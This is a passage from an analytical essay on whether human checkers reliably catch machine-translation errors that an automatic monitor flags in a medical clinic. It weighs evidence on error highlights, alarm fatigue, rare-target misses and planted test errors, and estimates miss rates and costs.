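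Comparisons with six translators per group don't settle whether highlights draw attention away from errors they don't mark, as some people fear. When xCOMET failed to highlight an invented addition, only half of the translators with its highlights corrected the error, compared with all six who had no highlights. In three other cases, all involving wrong acronyms, a set of highlights missed a planted error in both languages, but the translators with highlights still did better than those without.

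The counts of major errors are just as inconsistent. In Italian, translators left more major errors with either automatic method's highlights than with no highlights, and very few with the professionals' highlights. In Dutch, they left the most with the professionals' highlights. Each figure is an average over three translators, and translators differed greatly in how much they chose to change. The results most clearly show that highlights help with some planted errors but don't make a checker reliable.

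Several translators disliked the highlights. One called them "more of an eye distraction" because they often marked correct text. Others ignored the highlights after finding errors that had not been marked. Highlights had no consistent effect on speed. On medical texts, two-thirds of the translators given highlights worked more slowly with them than they later did without them, while on social media posts two-thirds worked faster.

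The fastest translators got through more than 300 characters a minute. At that rate, the kidney sentence would take 13 seconds. An on-call checker also has to listen to the audio and read the preceding turns, so the assumed 45 seconds per check is plausible.

These translators were editing whole documents, and a checker who is given one flagged sentence and the reason for the flag may do better. But in the English–Russian test by Popov and colleagues, an expert whose only task was to mark errors found 65% of the severe ones. Of the clinic's 20 faulty segments per 1,000, the original monitor flags 16. If checkers catch 60% of those instead of 80%, they correct 9.6, and just over half of the 20 faults still reach the patient.

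### When most alarms are false

All three experiments contained many faulty translations. A checker on call would see far fewer, because only 14% of the original monitor's alarms are real. Research on hospital alarms and visual search suggests that seeing so few errors could make checkers even less reliable.

Hospital staff have dealt with false alarms for decades. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* (2021) cites research in which 86% to 99.5% of patient monitor alarms were false. Intensive care nurses received 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day, and some ignored alarms or switched them off. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) describes the consequences of this "alarm fatigue" as fewer and slower responses. According to *Alarm-Related Workload in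 Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (2018), the US Food and Drug Administration has reported 566 alarm-related patient deaths.

The clinic's monitor would fall within the hospital range, since 86% of its alarms are false. The workload is similar too. In the earlier example, a service has 14 checkers and 800 alarms an hour, so each checker would handle about 57 an hour, or about 460 in an eight-hour shift.

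The hospital figures show that frequent false alarms and ignored alarms occur together. They don't show how much each extra false alarm reduces attention, so they can't predict a translation checker's miss rate. Unlike a nurse, who hears alarms while caring for patients and can leave one unanswered, a checker has no other task, and the software holds the segment until they decide. A checker's fatigue would more likely show up as a habit of pressing "release" after a glance, which is harder to detect than an unanswered alarm.

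### When faults are rare

People who search images for a target miss it more often when it seldom appears. In the original experiment, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images, but 30% when they appeared in only 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that across many tasks, miss rates have risen from 10% to 30–40% when researchers made targets rarer and changed nothing else. Radiologists and airport security officers are affected in much the same way as novices.

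A monitor partly protects its checkers from this effect, because faults are more common in the segments it flags (14%) than in all segments (2%). This protection disappears as translation improves. After the upgrade in the earlier example, only about 3% of flagged segments had a fault.

Nobody has measured the effect of rare targets in translation checking, and the comparison with medical images has limits. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) distinguishes watching for brief signals from examining images that stay in view until the person moves on. Rare targets are a problem in both tasks. Text on a screen stays in view like a medical image, but speech is gone once the checker has heard it, unless they can replay it.

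A bigger difference is that anyone who looks at a letter T can see what it is, while recognizing a faulty translation may take thought, and qualified people often disagree about it. Some apparent misses in translation are therefore differences of opinion. Such disagreement affects doses and lost negations less than wording.

### Fewer alarms and stated reasons

The obvious remedy is to reduce false alarms. If the clinic cut its false alarm rate from 10% to 1% without missing more faults, 62% of its alarms would be real. In the visual search experiment, people missed only 7% of targets when the target rate was lower than that, at 50%. Fewer false alarms should also reduce alarm fatigue, though the evidence from hospitals and laboratories is indirect. Sarti and colleagues found that highlights made by professionals did little better than automatic ones, but the professionals' highlights left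 about a third of the planted errors unmarked, so the study did not test perfect alarms.

An alarm can also include the reason for it. Many of the doctors in Mehandru and colleagues' experiment wanted to know where the errors were and of what kind. The results from Ki and colleagues suggest that the reason should give the person something to compare, such as "The source has 5 and the translation has 50", rather than a judgment to agree with, such as "This translation is inaccurate". Their experiment tested people who knew only one language, but it is reasonable to guess that bilingual checkers would benefit too.

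### Planted test errors

Airports in many countries insert fake guns and explosives into the X-ray images of real bags, and tell the screener afterwards that the threat was a test. A clinic could test its checkers the same way by adding segments with known errors to their queue.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether such planted cases help people find real targets. In one experiment, 32 students looked for a T or an O among similar shapes, with each target appearing in 10% of the displays. In some blocks, the researchers added displays that always contained a target and, after the students answered, showed them where the target was. The share of real targets found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, which cut misses by about a quarter, with no significant change in false alarms.

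Planted errors have to resemble the real ones. In another experiment, all the planted targets were of one kind, and the students got no better at finding the other kind. A clinic that plants only wrong doses should not expect its checkers to find more cases where the interpreter left out a word such as "not".

Eye tracking showed that the planted shapes worked by changing where the students looked. The students looked first at shapes like the planted ones, so they looked at the target more often, but they were no better at recognising it once they had looked at it. A highlight already shows a translation checker where to look, so planted errors may not help the translators who left highlighted errors in place.

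Becker and colleagues added one planted display for every three to five real ones. At that rate, the clinic would need 23 to 38 extra checks for every 114 alarms. If the benefit carried over and reduced the checkers' miss rate from 40% to 30%, they would catch 1.6 more faults per 1,000 segments. At $2 a check, each extra fault caught would cost about $30 to $50, well below the $500 of harm assumed in the standard case.

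Some of the evidence is unfavourable. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that planting test cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes seven attempts to reduce misses of rare targets, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

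The main alternative is to add a second checker. If two people each missed 40% of faults independently, both would miss 16%. The second would recheck the roughly 104 segments per 1,000 that the first had approved, at about $54 for each extra fault caught. But people tend to miss the same difficult errors, so the real gain would be smaller and the cost per fault higher.

Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which people became reluctant to report rare targets only when they were told after each answer whether they were right. Apparently, after being told many times that they were right to report nothing, they came to expect nothing. A clinic could therefore give checkers feedback on the planted errors without confirming every false alarm. Withholding that confirmation may have less effect in translation, because checkers can usually see for themselves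 that a flagged segment is fine.

Even if planted errors did not improve checkers' attention, the clinic could use them to estimate how many errors its checkers miss. Airports already use test images this way, and in the United States a screener whose monthly results fall below a set standard has to retrain. If the clinic's checkers caught 40 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate would probably be between about 69% and 91%. The software would have to keep every planted segment away from patients and send tests only when no real alarm is waiting.
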